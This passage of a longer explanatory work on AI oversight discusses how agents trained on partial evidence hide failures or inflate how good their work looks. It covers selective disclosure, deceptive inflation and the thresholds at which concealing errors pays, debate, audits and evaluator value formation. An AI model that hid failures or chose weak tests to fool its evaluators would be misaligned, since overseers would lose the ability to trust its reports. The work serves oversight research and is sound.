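The agent's advantage depends on the verdict being all or nothing. Suppose the evaluator instead reports the probability that the program is sound, and the agent's reward is proportional to that number. With the weak tests, the evaluator reports 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3. Every other choice of tests gives the same average, so the agent no longer gains by choosing weak ones. This holds only if evaluators know how weak the tests are and adjust for it correctly.

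### What silence means

The prosecutor had to choose an investigation before knowing its result, and then had to report that result. An agent that has already seen its test results can choose which ones to show. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper from the same year, studied senders of this kind, who cannot lie but can withhold information.

Suppose an agent knows how many of ten tests its program passed and can either prove the number or say nothing. If the program passed all ten, the agent will show the result, so an evaluator who gets no result can rule out ten. An agent whose program passed nine would then rather prove it than have the evaluator group it with worse programs, so the evaluator can rule out nine too. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until silence can only mean that the program failed every test. Economists call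 this unravelling. In Milgrom's sales example, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

Unravelling requires evaluators to know that the agent has the results, that it could show them without effort or expense, and that it couldn't fake them. Evaluators also have to infer that withheld results are unfavorable, which the naive readers in Guo and Spiess's model would not do.

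Evaluators often don't know whether there was any evidence to show, as with the log in the installation example. Suppose 70 of every 100 programs are sound, and a conclusive test result exists for half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones. The agent shows the good results and withholds the bad ones. The evaluator then sees no result for 35 sound programs and all 30 unsound ones, so a program without a result is 54% likely to be sound. The evaluator approves these programs along with the 35 that have good results, so all 100 get through.

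If results exist for 80% of programs, only 14 sound programs come without a result, along with the same 30 unsound ones. A program without a result then has a 32% chance of being sound, so the evaluator rejects all such programs, including the 14 sound ones, which can't be told apart from programs whose failures the agent hid. The evaluator switches from accepting to rejecting programs without a result when results exist for four sevenths of programs, or about 57%. An overseer can therefore make hiding failures less useful to the agent by running more tests and telling evaluators how often results exist, without forcing anyone to disclose the results.

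### Training without a deliberate persuader

The prosecutor plans the investigation, but training can produce similar behaviour in an agent that has no plan to persuade anyone. It only has to reinforce whatever evaluators prefer when they see part of the record. Lang and colleagues analyse this by comparing the true return of a run with its apparent return, which is the return the evaluator expects after seeing the log. The difference consists of two errors, at most one of which is above zero for any given run:

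Apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues use the average errors to define two kinds of failure, both relative to some reference behaviour, normally the best one.

- An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate it more than the reference behaviour and its apparent return is higher.
- An agent shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it less than the reference behaviour and its true return is lower.

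Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, which can make it look like a virtue. Lang and colleagues, however, compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Under their theorem, if training on partial evidence produces a behaviour that has the highest apparent return but isn't truly best, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best behaviour that doesn't have the highest apparent return. The result requires that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the evaluator follows the logistic choice model using expected returns. It also requires that the developer has unlimited comparisons, treats them as if the evaluator had seen everything, and then trains the agent to maximise the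 apparent return.

The proof follows from the equation above. The trained behaviour has a higher apparent return than the best behaviour but a lower true return, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be higher. It must therefore have higher overestimation or lower underestimation. If its overestimation is higher, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its apparent return is also higher. If its underestimation is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its true return is also lower.

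The four simulated cases described earlier show both. The table gives the average true and apparent returns in each case, assuming the evaluator subtracts 1 point each for a hidden CUDA failure and verbose NumPy output.

| Task and evaluator | Best behaviour | True / apparent return | Behaviour after training | True / apparent return | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Attempt openly | 3.5 / 3.5 | Attempt with errors hidden | 3 / 4.5 | Deceptive inflation |
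| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Stop after drivers | 1 / −4.4 | Attempt openly | −2.5 / −2.5 | Overjustification |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust in silence | Install quietly | 3 / 2.75 | Stop after Python | 1 / 5.5 | Both |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust in silence | Install quietly | 3 / 0.75 | Install verbosely | 2.5 / 2.5 | Overjustification |

In the second case, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because this evaluator rates a visible failure above a silence that might conceal one. In the third, the agent doesn't try to install NumPy. The evaluator assumes that silence means success, so the agent gets most of the credit without risking a visible failure.

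In the CUDA task, hiding a failure pays when the silent log looks better than the visible error. If *p* is the evaluator's suspicion and *r* the penalty for concealment, the silent log has an apparent return of 1 − *p*(5 + *r*), which is above −4 when:

*p* < 5 / (5 + *r*)

The agent therefore benefits from honesty only if the evaluator is more than 83% suspicious when *r* = 1, or more than 42% suspicious when *r* = 7. Lang and colleagues trained agents in simulation with many combinations of penalty and suspicion, and the agents switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly at the thresholds the formula gives. More suspicion isn't always better, because when the installation will probably fail, the same high suspicion causes the overjustification in the second case.

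Training and the prosecutor exploit different weaknesses. Lang and colleagues note that if an evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true returns would be equal on average, and training would find the best behaviour. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge has that kind of knowledge, but the prosecutor still gains because the judge convicts once the probability of guilt reaches one half. So teaching evaluators how an agent behaves protects against the errors in the table, but it doesn't protect a yes-or-no verdict from a party that can choose weak tests.

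As evidence of this problem outside these small examples, Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models learned deceptive behaviour when trained with limited oversight, such as partial observations or evaluators who were short of time.

### How much a misaligned sender can teach

A case with many facts can turn out better than it did for the prosecutor's judge, who learned nothing useful. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) describes a person who must guess *n* yes-or-no facts and wants to get as many right as possible. An AI system has access to all the facts, and its objective is to have the person guess "yes" as often as possible. It commits to a rule for what to report, and the person knows the rule and reasons perfectly.

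Suppose a person must guess whether each of ten components works, and each has a 30% chance of working. With no report, the person guesses "no" every time and gets seven right on average. With an honest report, they would get all ten right. Yachbes and Tardos prove that a report chosen to maximise the number of "yes" guesses can raise the average to at most 8.5, halfway between seven and ten.

1. For any component, add one point for a correct guess and one point for a "yes" guess. The total can't exceed 1 if the component is broken or 2 if it works. Three of the ten components work on average, so the expected number of correct guesses plus the expected number of "yes" guesses can't exceed 13.
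2. The AI system can always get a substantial number of "yes" guesses. It can draw a second, imaginary set of components from the same probabilities and report both sets without revealing which is real. Whenever a component works in at least one set, the person has no reason to prefer "no". This produces 5.1 "yes" guesses on average in the example, and the general formula guarantees at least 4.5.
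3. A system that maximises "yes" guesses gets at least 4.5 too, which leaves at most 13 − 4.5 = 8.5 correct guesses.

In general, the person can't do better than halfway between their accuracy without a report and perfect accuracy. Anyone can get at least half of the facts right by guessing the more likely answer each time, so the report can't multiply the person's accuracy by more than 3/2.

The 3/2 limit means that the person's accuracy after the AI system's report is at most 3/2 times their accuracy from prior knowledge alone. The person may gain nothing. The limit is also generous, because if several reporting rules suit the AI system equally well, the calculation uses the one that is best for the person.

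If the ten components work or fail independently, the person gains nothing from the report. The AI system can treat each component as a separate trial and use the prosecutor's method to get six "yes" guesses. By the first step, at most seven of the person's guesses are then correct, the same as with no report. The person can gain when the facts are correlated, because one report has to cover all of them and may not be the best one for the AI system on each. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six correlated facts in which the person's accuracy rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. They don't know whether the ratio gets closer to 3/2 in any other case.

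This is a reason for overseers to ask about facts that are correlated. An agent can describe ten unrelated properties of its work as selectively as it likes, but if hidden errors also tend to slow the program down and lengthen the log, the agent may find it harder to present all three favourably.

### When an aligned assistant hides evidence

Someone can remove evidence without having other aims. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies an AI assistant that has the same goals as the person it helps, though at first only the person knows what those goals are. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that gives the person less information, in Blackwell's sense, than another action with the same effects and rewards.

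Such an assistant often has good reason to reveal errors. In one example, it installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person does best not to run it and scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person can see whether CUDA works and run the experiment only when it does, which averages 0.5 points. The assistant shares in that gain, whereas the installation agent described earlier was rewarded for how its log looked.

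Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing the person doesn't and the person responds in the best possible way. They also identify three situations in which interference can help.

The assistant may have private information that it can share only by changing what the person sees. In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. If it could instead tell the person which version to install, it could leave the list alone, provided that sending the message had no downside and the person understood it.

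Whether this counts as hiding something depends on what the person knows. Someone who doesn't know why entries are missing learns less from the short list than from the full one, but someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, the assistant's rule for all situations. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, that avoids the second kind.

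An assistant may also interfere to learn what a person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for them between a computer of that kind and one with graphics processors, but doesn't know which they prefer. It can make one of the present options falsely appear to have graphics processors and see which one the person picks. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the person can state the preference directly, or is willing to signal it through a choice that doesn't otherwise reflect what they want.

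The third reason is that people make mistakes. In another example, someone chooses between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page shows the exact values. A summary shows only which option is better, so someone who reads it expects that option to be worth 4. With β = 1 in the logistic model, a person who reads the summary picks the better option 98% of the time, for an average return of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The summary leads to slightly better decisions because it hides when the choice matters little.

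Emmons and colleagues measured how interference affected the average return in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The person could see the first number for every product, but the assistant could hide it for up to four of them. The assistant could see the second number for some products. When the assistant had no private information, each additional product it blocked lowered the average return. The more it knew, the more products it was worth blocking, up to a point, because blocking also removed information the person had. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by blocking four of the five products and so making the choice itself.

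To judge whether an omission was helpful, an overseer has to look at the assistant's policy across many cases and at what the evaluator knew about that policy. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they are interfering and let users override the interference.

### Verifiable evidence and rules fixed in advance

Requiring verifiable evidence, such as signed test results or logs that the agent can't edit, prevents outright fabrication. It can also prevent concealment if evaluators know which tests the agent ran. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a prosecutor who may withhold some or all of a result but can't misstate it. If the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ran, the possible outcomes are the same as when the prosecutor has to report everything. But the prosecutor still gets convictions in 60% of cases by choosing which investigation to run.

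Major medical journals consider a randomised clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients, so readers can find out which trials exist. An overseer could similarly require an agent to declare its tests before running them, and could store the results where the agent can't change them. A declared test with no result would then count against the agent.

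The overseer should write the selection rule, or at least set a minimum standard for the tests, because asking an agent to fix its own rule in advance can make matters worse. The prosecutor also commits in advance, and benefits from doing so. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit to an investigation does at least as well as under any other form of communication, including the disclosure after the fact that Milgrom and Grossman studied. If conclusive evidence already exists and the prosecutor can only decide whether to show it, unravelling brings convictions down to 30%.

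The overseer may not have to show everything in every case. Suppose the overseer reveals the installation agent's commands in a random share *a* of runs, using a record that the agent can't alter, and the reward used in training averages the evaluator's expected returns. For the evaluator with *r* = 1 and 50% suspicion, a hidden failure has an apparent return of −5 when the commands are shown and −2 when they aren't, for an average of −2 − 3*a*. A visible failure always has a return of −4, so hiding a failure earns less than leaving it visible once *a* is above two thirds. For the evaluator with *r* = 7 and 25% suspicion, the average is −2 − 9*a*, so showing the commands in 23% of runs is enough.

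An overseer could reduce the first figure by adding a penalty whenever an inspection uncovers concealment. With an extra penalty of 17 points, inspecting slightly more than 10% of runs is enough for the evaluator with *r* = 1. But the reward then no longer measures what the evaluator values, so the overseer should keep the penalty out of any data used to learn those values.

### Tests the developer cannot predict

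Letting an independent evaluator choose the tests removes the prosecutor's advantage, but creates a new problem if the developer knows the tests in advance. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model an independent body that wants AI systems to do well on everything that matters to society but knows only some of the relevant tasks. If it publishes a fixed set of tests, a developer who wants a high score has no reason to work on anything else. This is true even if nobody leaks the individual questions, because a developer can train for a type of task without seeing them.

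Truong and colleagues propose that the testing body keep its tests private and draw one at random after the developer finishes the model. The developer then does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it considers each. These tasks can include ones the testing body has never heard of, if the developer assumes the body knows about them. The closer the developer's expectations are to what matters to society, the closer the resulting model is to the best possible one.

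The arrangement loses its force with repeated use, since every test the developer sees reveals more about what the body is likely to ask. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting shortfall, assuming that the developer's initial expectations match what matters to society:

Shortfall ≤ 4B × *kt* / (*kt* + N)

Here *k* is the number of tasks revealed in each round, *t* is the number of rounds, *N* is the total number of tasks, and *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. The shortfall can never exceed *B*, so the formula guarantees nothing once its bound reaches *B*. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, this happens in the 17th round. Revealing one task per round extends the guarantee to 133 rounds, but a score based on one task has roughly eight times the variance of a score based on eight.

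The testing body can also correct its blind spots, using reports from users or audits of which skills its tasks cover. Truong and colleagues simulated this with a pool of 400 tasks built from the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, and the testing body initially knew about tasks for only four. The shortfall kept growing from round to round without correction, but rose at first and then fell when the testing body made corrections. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, and Truong and colleagues observe that many public benchmarks operate this way.

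The simulation assumes a developer who responds perfectly to incentives, and the theory depends on expectations that are hard to measure. Private tests also make it harder for the public to check the testing body's work, so an overseer who uses them would need someone else to audit them.

### Opposing selectors

A defence lawyer who could order a conclusive test would spoil the prosecutor's plan. After an incriminating result, the judge considers guilt 50% likely and is about to convict. A conclusive test at that point would clear half of these defendants, reducing the conviction rate from 60% to 30%. This works even if the defence doesn't care about the truth, as long as it benefits from revealing what the prosecutor left out.

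In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this kind of opposition to supervise AI systems. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries to win. In one example, an agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and its opponent recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't need to know all the relevant facts, because each agent has a reason to bring up the ones that hurt the other's case.

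An opponent can greatly reduce how much an evaluator has to read. Suppose an agent claims that a log of a million lines contains exactly twelve suppressed errors, and it must also say how many are in each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The agent then divides that half the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single line, which the evaluator can read. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a count of prime numbers. They prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many complex games.

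The debate proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say this assumption needs testing in each setting. The proposal also requires any part of the record that the agents reveal to be genuine. If two agents argue about whether a coin landed heads and nobody can look at the coin, the debate is useless.

Their first experiment, in 2018, used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, and each claimed that it showed a particular digit. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge decided between the two claims using only those pixels. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them.

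| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Judge's accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did better with four pixels chosen in a debate than with six random ones. But part of the improvement comes from the format, because the judge had to pick from ten digits when it saw random pixels and from only two in a debate. A fairer baseline would have given it random pixels and the same two options.

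Later studies used people and text instead of a neural network and pixels. In a 2022 experiment with questions about long stories, debate did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions from the same collection and found that it did. Its debaters could support their arguments with quotations from the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three explanations from the 2023 researchers for the different result: their debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read any of the story, which left a larger knowledge gap for the debaters to fill. Another 2024 study found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Researchers have since tried debate with fact-checkers.

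A larger gap in knowledge also makes it easier for a dishonest debater to mislead the judge. Earlier experiments with human debaters, mostly on tricky physics questions, revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater defending a wrong answer can build a long, complicated argument that the honest opponent may be unable to rebut briefly and clearly. The search through the log works only because the opponent can tell which half contains the wrong count.

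The two sides' interests also need to differ in the right way. Yachbes and Tardos describe a 2025 result by Natalie Collina and colleagues about a person advised by several AI agents whose goals all differ from the person's. Competition among the agents can serve the person about as well as a perfectly aligned agent would if some weighted mixture of their goals comes close to the person's own. Two agents that both benefit when the same work is approved don't meet this condition, because no mixture of their goals gives weight to the work's flaws.

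Identifying digits and answering questions about stories are tasks with right answers, so researchers could measure whether debate led judges to them. They can't do this when the debate is about how much a hidden error matters, because there is no reference answer to check against. If an evaluator changes their mind during such a debate, the winning agent may have helped them see what they already cared about, or it may have persuaded them to care about something else.

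## Whether evidence reveals values or changes them

Premise 6 is hard to check from verdicts alone. If an evaluator approves a run and then rejects it after reading a list of suppressed errors, the list may have revealed an existing objection or created a new one, and the overseer would see the same change of verdict either way.

### Four ways to change a verdict

Suppose an evaluator in the two-feature example picks the completed run, which hides errors, over the failed one 50% of the time. After the overseer changes what the evaluator sees, the rate drops to 27%. With β = 1, at least four different changes in the evaluator would each produce these numbers.

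| What changes | Why 50% before | Why 27% after |
|---|---|---|
| A factual belief | The evaluator has weights of 1 on completion and −2 on hidden errors, but sees only the output and thinks it 50% likely that the completed run alone hid errors | The full log confirms that it did |
| Attention | The evaluator has the same weights and the full log, but thinks about hidden errors in only half of the judgments | The overseer highlights the suppressed errors |
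| How values become an answer | The evaluator has the same weights and considers everything, but half the time takes "Which run is better?" to mean "Which run got more done?" | The overseer asks which run they would rather have had |
| The values themselves | The evaluator has a weight of only −1 on hidden errors | The evaluator reads a stream of indignant comments about concealment, which contain no new facts, and the weight becomes −2 |

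For attention and the misread question, the 50% is an average. The evaluator picks the completed run 73% of the time when ignoring hidden errors and 27% when counting them.

The overseer can separate these explanations with other observations, but not with more judgments of the same pair. If a belief changed, the evaluator will also give a different answer to "How likely is it that the completed run hid errors?" An evaluator who knew about the errors but didn't think about them will give the same answer both times. For that evaluator, a neutral reminder of everything in the log should lower the 50% about as much as the highlighting did. To check for a misread question, the overseer can reword the question without changing the evidence.

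To detect a change in values, the overseer can return to the simple case in which both runs complete the task and only one hides errors. An evaluator whose weight stays at −2 picks the run with hidden errors 12% of the time both before and after reading the comments, while one whose weight moves from −1 to −2 goes from 27% to 12%. The overseer has to ask about this case before showing the comments, and should ask again some weeks later in case the change was temporary. A randomly chosen group that never reads the comments would show how much people's answers change without them.

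Only a change in values directly contradicts premise 6. The evidence is meant to correct beliefs, and a misread question is a fault in the measurement. Effects on attention are harder to classify. Highlighting can remind people of something they care about, but it also leaves them less attention for everything else, and the overseer chooses what to highlight.

### Experiments on how values become answers

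In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people turn their values into answers without changing the values. Researchers usually look for the choice model, or rule for comparing clips, that best matches people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer according to a given model.

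They worked mainly with two rules. Partial return is the sum of the rewards within a clip. Regret measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones. When nothing in the task is random, it is:

Regret = best possible score from the start − (points in the clip + best possible score from where the clip ends)

In the paper's example, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the task. One of two clips earns more points, but the other shows better decisions. Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best possible score is 45, and each clip lasts three moves.

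| | Drives away from the goal to a coin | Drives towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | −2 + 42 = 40 | −3 + 48 = 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Two people can agree on what every move, coin and goal is worth but still choose differently between clips. With β = 1, someone who judges by partial return picks the coin clip 73% of the time, while someone who judges by regret picks it less than 1% of the time. An overseer who assumes the wrong rule will therefore infer the wrong values from their choices.

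In the experiments, a delivery van drove around a grid with coins, roadblocks, a destination, and sheep that it had to avoid. Participants first learned what everything was worth, partly by playing. They then compared up to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing these comparisons:

- *Showing scores.* Participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while choosing, but nobody told them to use it.
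- *Training.* Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. The researchers then asked them which path scored higher on that quantity. In a follow-up, participants had the same training but judged clips from a space game with different rewards.
- *Changing the question.* Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

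A second follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so results depended on luck as well as on decisions. The researchers therefore tested a third rule, change in expected return, which also counts where the van happens to end up. To encourage people to use this rule, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

| Method | Target rule | People (treated / control) | Choices that fit the rule (control → treated) | Significant shift | Learned rewards gave near-best behaviour |
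|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% → 75% | Yes | More often |
| Scores shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% → 76% | Yes | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | Yes | Less often |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% → 75% | Yes | More often |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% → 86% | Yes | More often |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% → 73% | No | More often |
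| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | Yes | More often |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% → 69% | No | More often |
| Question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 68% → 69% | No | More often |
| Question, tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 66% → 61% | No | Mixed |

Showing the scores had a large effect but isn't practical, because an overseer who could calculate them would already know the evaluator's values. The other methods don't need this knowledge. The significance tests treat every choice as a separate observation, but nine or ten people made all the choices in each group. A few unusual participants could have had a large influence, so the results from these small groups are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also judged the effects on learned rewards by looking at graphs, without a formal test.

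Regret training did not carry over to the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired after learning two games and a difficult calculation. On seven-point scales, those trained in regret reported more trouble focusing than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0). The training also had less room to improve results, because the control group's choices already fitted regret 73% of the time. Still, the rewards learned from the regret group's choices were better than those learned from the control group's, which is hard to explain if the training didn't change how people chose.

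Partial-return training had the opposite result in the original game. People followed the rule more closely, but the learned rewards were poor. The researchers trace this at least partly to the choice of clips. If two clips are equally long, adding a point to the reward for every move doesn't affect the comparison. But it can matter a great deal in a task that ends at a destination, because a van that gains points by moving may score highest if it never arrives. Better-trained evaluators could not have made up for the lack of comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the learned rewards improved.

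Wording can also have unintended effects. The question about which path people would prefer to start with was meant to encourage change in expected return, but the only significant shift it produced was towards regret.

### The limits of taught values

These experiments can't show that a display leaves people's own values unchanged, because the researchers supplied the values. They told participants that a coin was worth 1 point and a sheep −50, and discarded data from people who did poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred a clip that ended at a sheep. This removed 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. Those who remained had learned the point values well and had little reason to form their own views about coins.

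Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider a related objection, that the displays and lessons merely taught people the point values better. They reply that a group that understood the values better should have fitted both rules better, but in the three main experiments each group fitted its own target rule best. This is a good reply, though the regret lessons may have helped a little with the game itself, since only 1 of 11 people who took them failed the checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The objection concerns how well people knew the values the researchers had given them. It doesn't address whether a display would change how much someone minds concealment, which researchers could test only by measuring that attitude before and after.

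The training experiment shows that people will follow a rule they only partly accept. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), participants trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule 4.2 on average, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3. Training evaluators in a rule makes their answers easier for an overseer to interpret, but the answers no longer reflect anything the rule leaves out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under several rules. For example, answers based on partial return show that people would rather win a lottery than lose it, and answers based on regret show that they consider buying a ticket a bad decision.

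### Preferences formed during the judgment

Premise 6 also assumes that evaluators have settled values before anyone asks about them. Psychologists have found many cases in which people's preferences seem to depend on how they encounter the options, such as whether they see them side by side (joint evaluation) or see only one (separate evaluation).

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more. Hsee argues that anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without something to compare it with.

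The same problem affects how strongly people seem to care about something. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, had 294 students rate a university applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.1 out of 10, and one with 1,400 points 5.8. Among students who also knew that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. The gap between the two applicants' ratings was therefore 0.7 in the first group and 5.3 in the second. An overseer who took this gap as a measure of values would conclude that the second group cared more than seven times as much about exam scores. An evaluator who reads that an agent suppressed 14 errors may likewise react mildly only because they don't know whether 14 is unusual.

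The range may have corrected the students' beliefs by giving them a fact they lacked. A missing fact is a less convincing explanation for another study that Hsee and colleagues review, in which people considered settlements of a dispute with a neighbour and always saw what each side would get. When people compared the two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues think that $600 is hard to judge without a comparison, while unequal treatment is easy to judge. They also find another explanation appealing, that comparisons encourage people to choose what they think they should want. We can't tell from either explanation how much these people really care about equality.

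Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this work to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers should check whether an annotator's response expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as showing no real preference and 14 as showing a preference constructed on the spot. Because they picked the cases for their inconsistency, these shares don't show how common either problem is overall.

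*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) treats collecting human feedback as partly a form of survey research and finds that it falls short of that field's standards. For example, it is often unclear whether the questions measure what developers intend and which population the annotators represent. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may change their objective during a series of choices, while the systems that learn from those choices treat it as fixed.

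If evaluators form their values while judging, an overseer may find different weights under every display, none of them the true ones. Ghafouri and colleagues don't go that far, because they think many judgments about clear differences in quality rest on stable preferences. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

### Better and worse conditions for judging

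Even if people's judgments depend on the conditions, some conditions may be better than others. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one of two dinnerware sets, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so its owner could throw away the rest and be no worse off. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, and it is hard to argue that theirs was the mistaken judgment.

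Joint evaluation isn't always better, however. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and picks the ugly pair because it sounds slightly clearer. At home, with no other pair for comparison, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but still sees the ugly speakers every day. AI annotators often compare two answers, while users typically read one, so annotators may reward differences that users would never notice. But a comparison helps an overseer writing a policy on hidden errors, because it makes the trade-off with task completion explicit.

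An overseer can therefore aim to learn how evaluators would judge under stated conditions that suit the purpose. Premise 6 then becomes the weaker claim that a display brings evaluators closer to those conditions. Choosing the conditions is partly a value judgment, which the overseer should make openly and before seeing the results.

The overseer can check whether judgments stay the same over time and across formats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% when their original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. These people could therefore have fixed values, since the standard choice model predicts the same 68% for people with fixed values who pick the better option 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Someone with no preference who chose at random would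 match their earlier choice half the time.

Changing the format is a harder test, because people can't pass it just by remembering their earlier answer. If an evaluator seems to mind hidden errors when comparing runs but not when rating them one at a time, the overseer hasn't found a weight for hidden errors that predicts both judgments. Reference points may help. In one of Hsee's experiments, 202 students valued two CD players that differed in sound distortion and in how many discs they held. Preferences reversed between joint and separate evaluation, but the reversal disappeared when the students were told the usual range of distortion.

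Consistent answers can still be misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else. A person whose values an earlier display has changed may also be consistent afterwards. Inconsistency may be a reason to trust evaluators less, but discarding inconsistent evaluators can also exclude a more permissive group. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

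The overseer can check whether evaluators keep their judgment after seeing the rest of the evidence, perhaps including simulated outcomes. Varying the order makes this test more informative. Half the evaluators could read the list of suppressed errors before seeing the finished work, and the other half could read it afterward. Both groups end up with the same facts, so if the evidence only corrects beliefs, they should reach the same verdicts on average. A difference would mean that the order affected something else, such as attention. Matching verdicts are less conclusive, because the full evidence could have changed both groups' values in the same way.

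Before showing any evidence, the overseer can ask evaluators which conditions they would trust, such as whether they would want to see the agent's commands before their verdict counts. If they would, that is a reason to think a verdict based on the commands represents their values better than one based on the log alone. Asking only afterwards is less useful, because people whose values have changed will probably endorse their new ones, even if a self-interested sender caused the change. But people asked beforehand may not foresee how the evidence will affect them. *General Evaluability Theory*, a later extension of the research on joint and separate evaluation, deals partly with how people mispredict their own sensitivity to differences.

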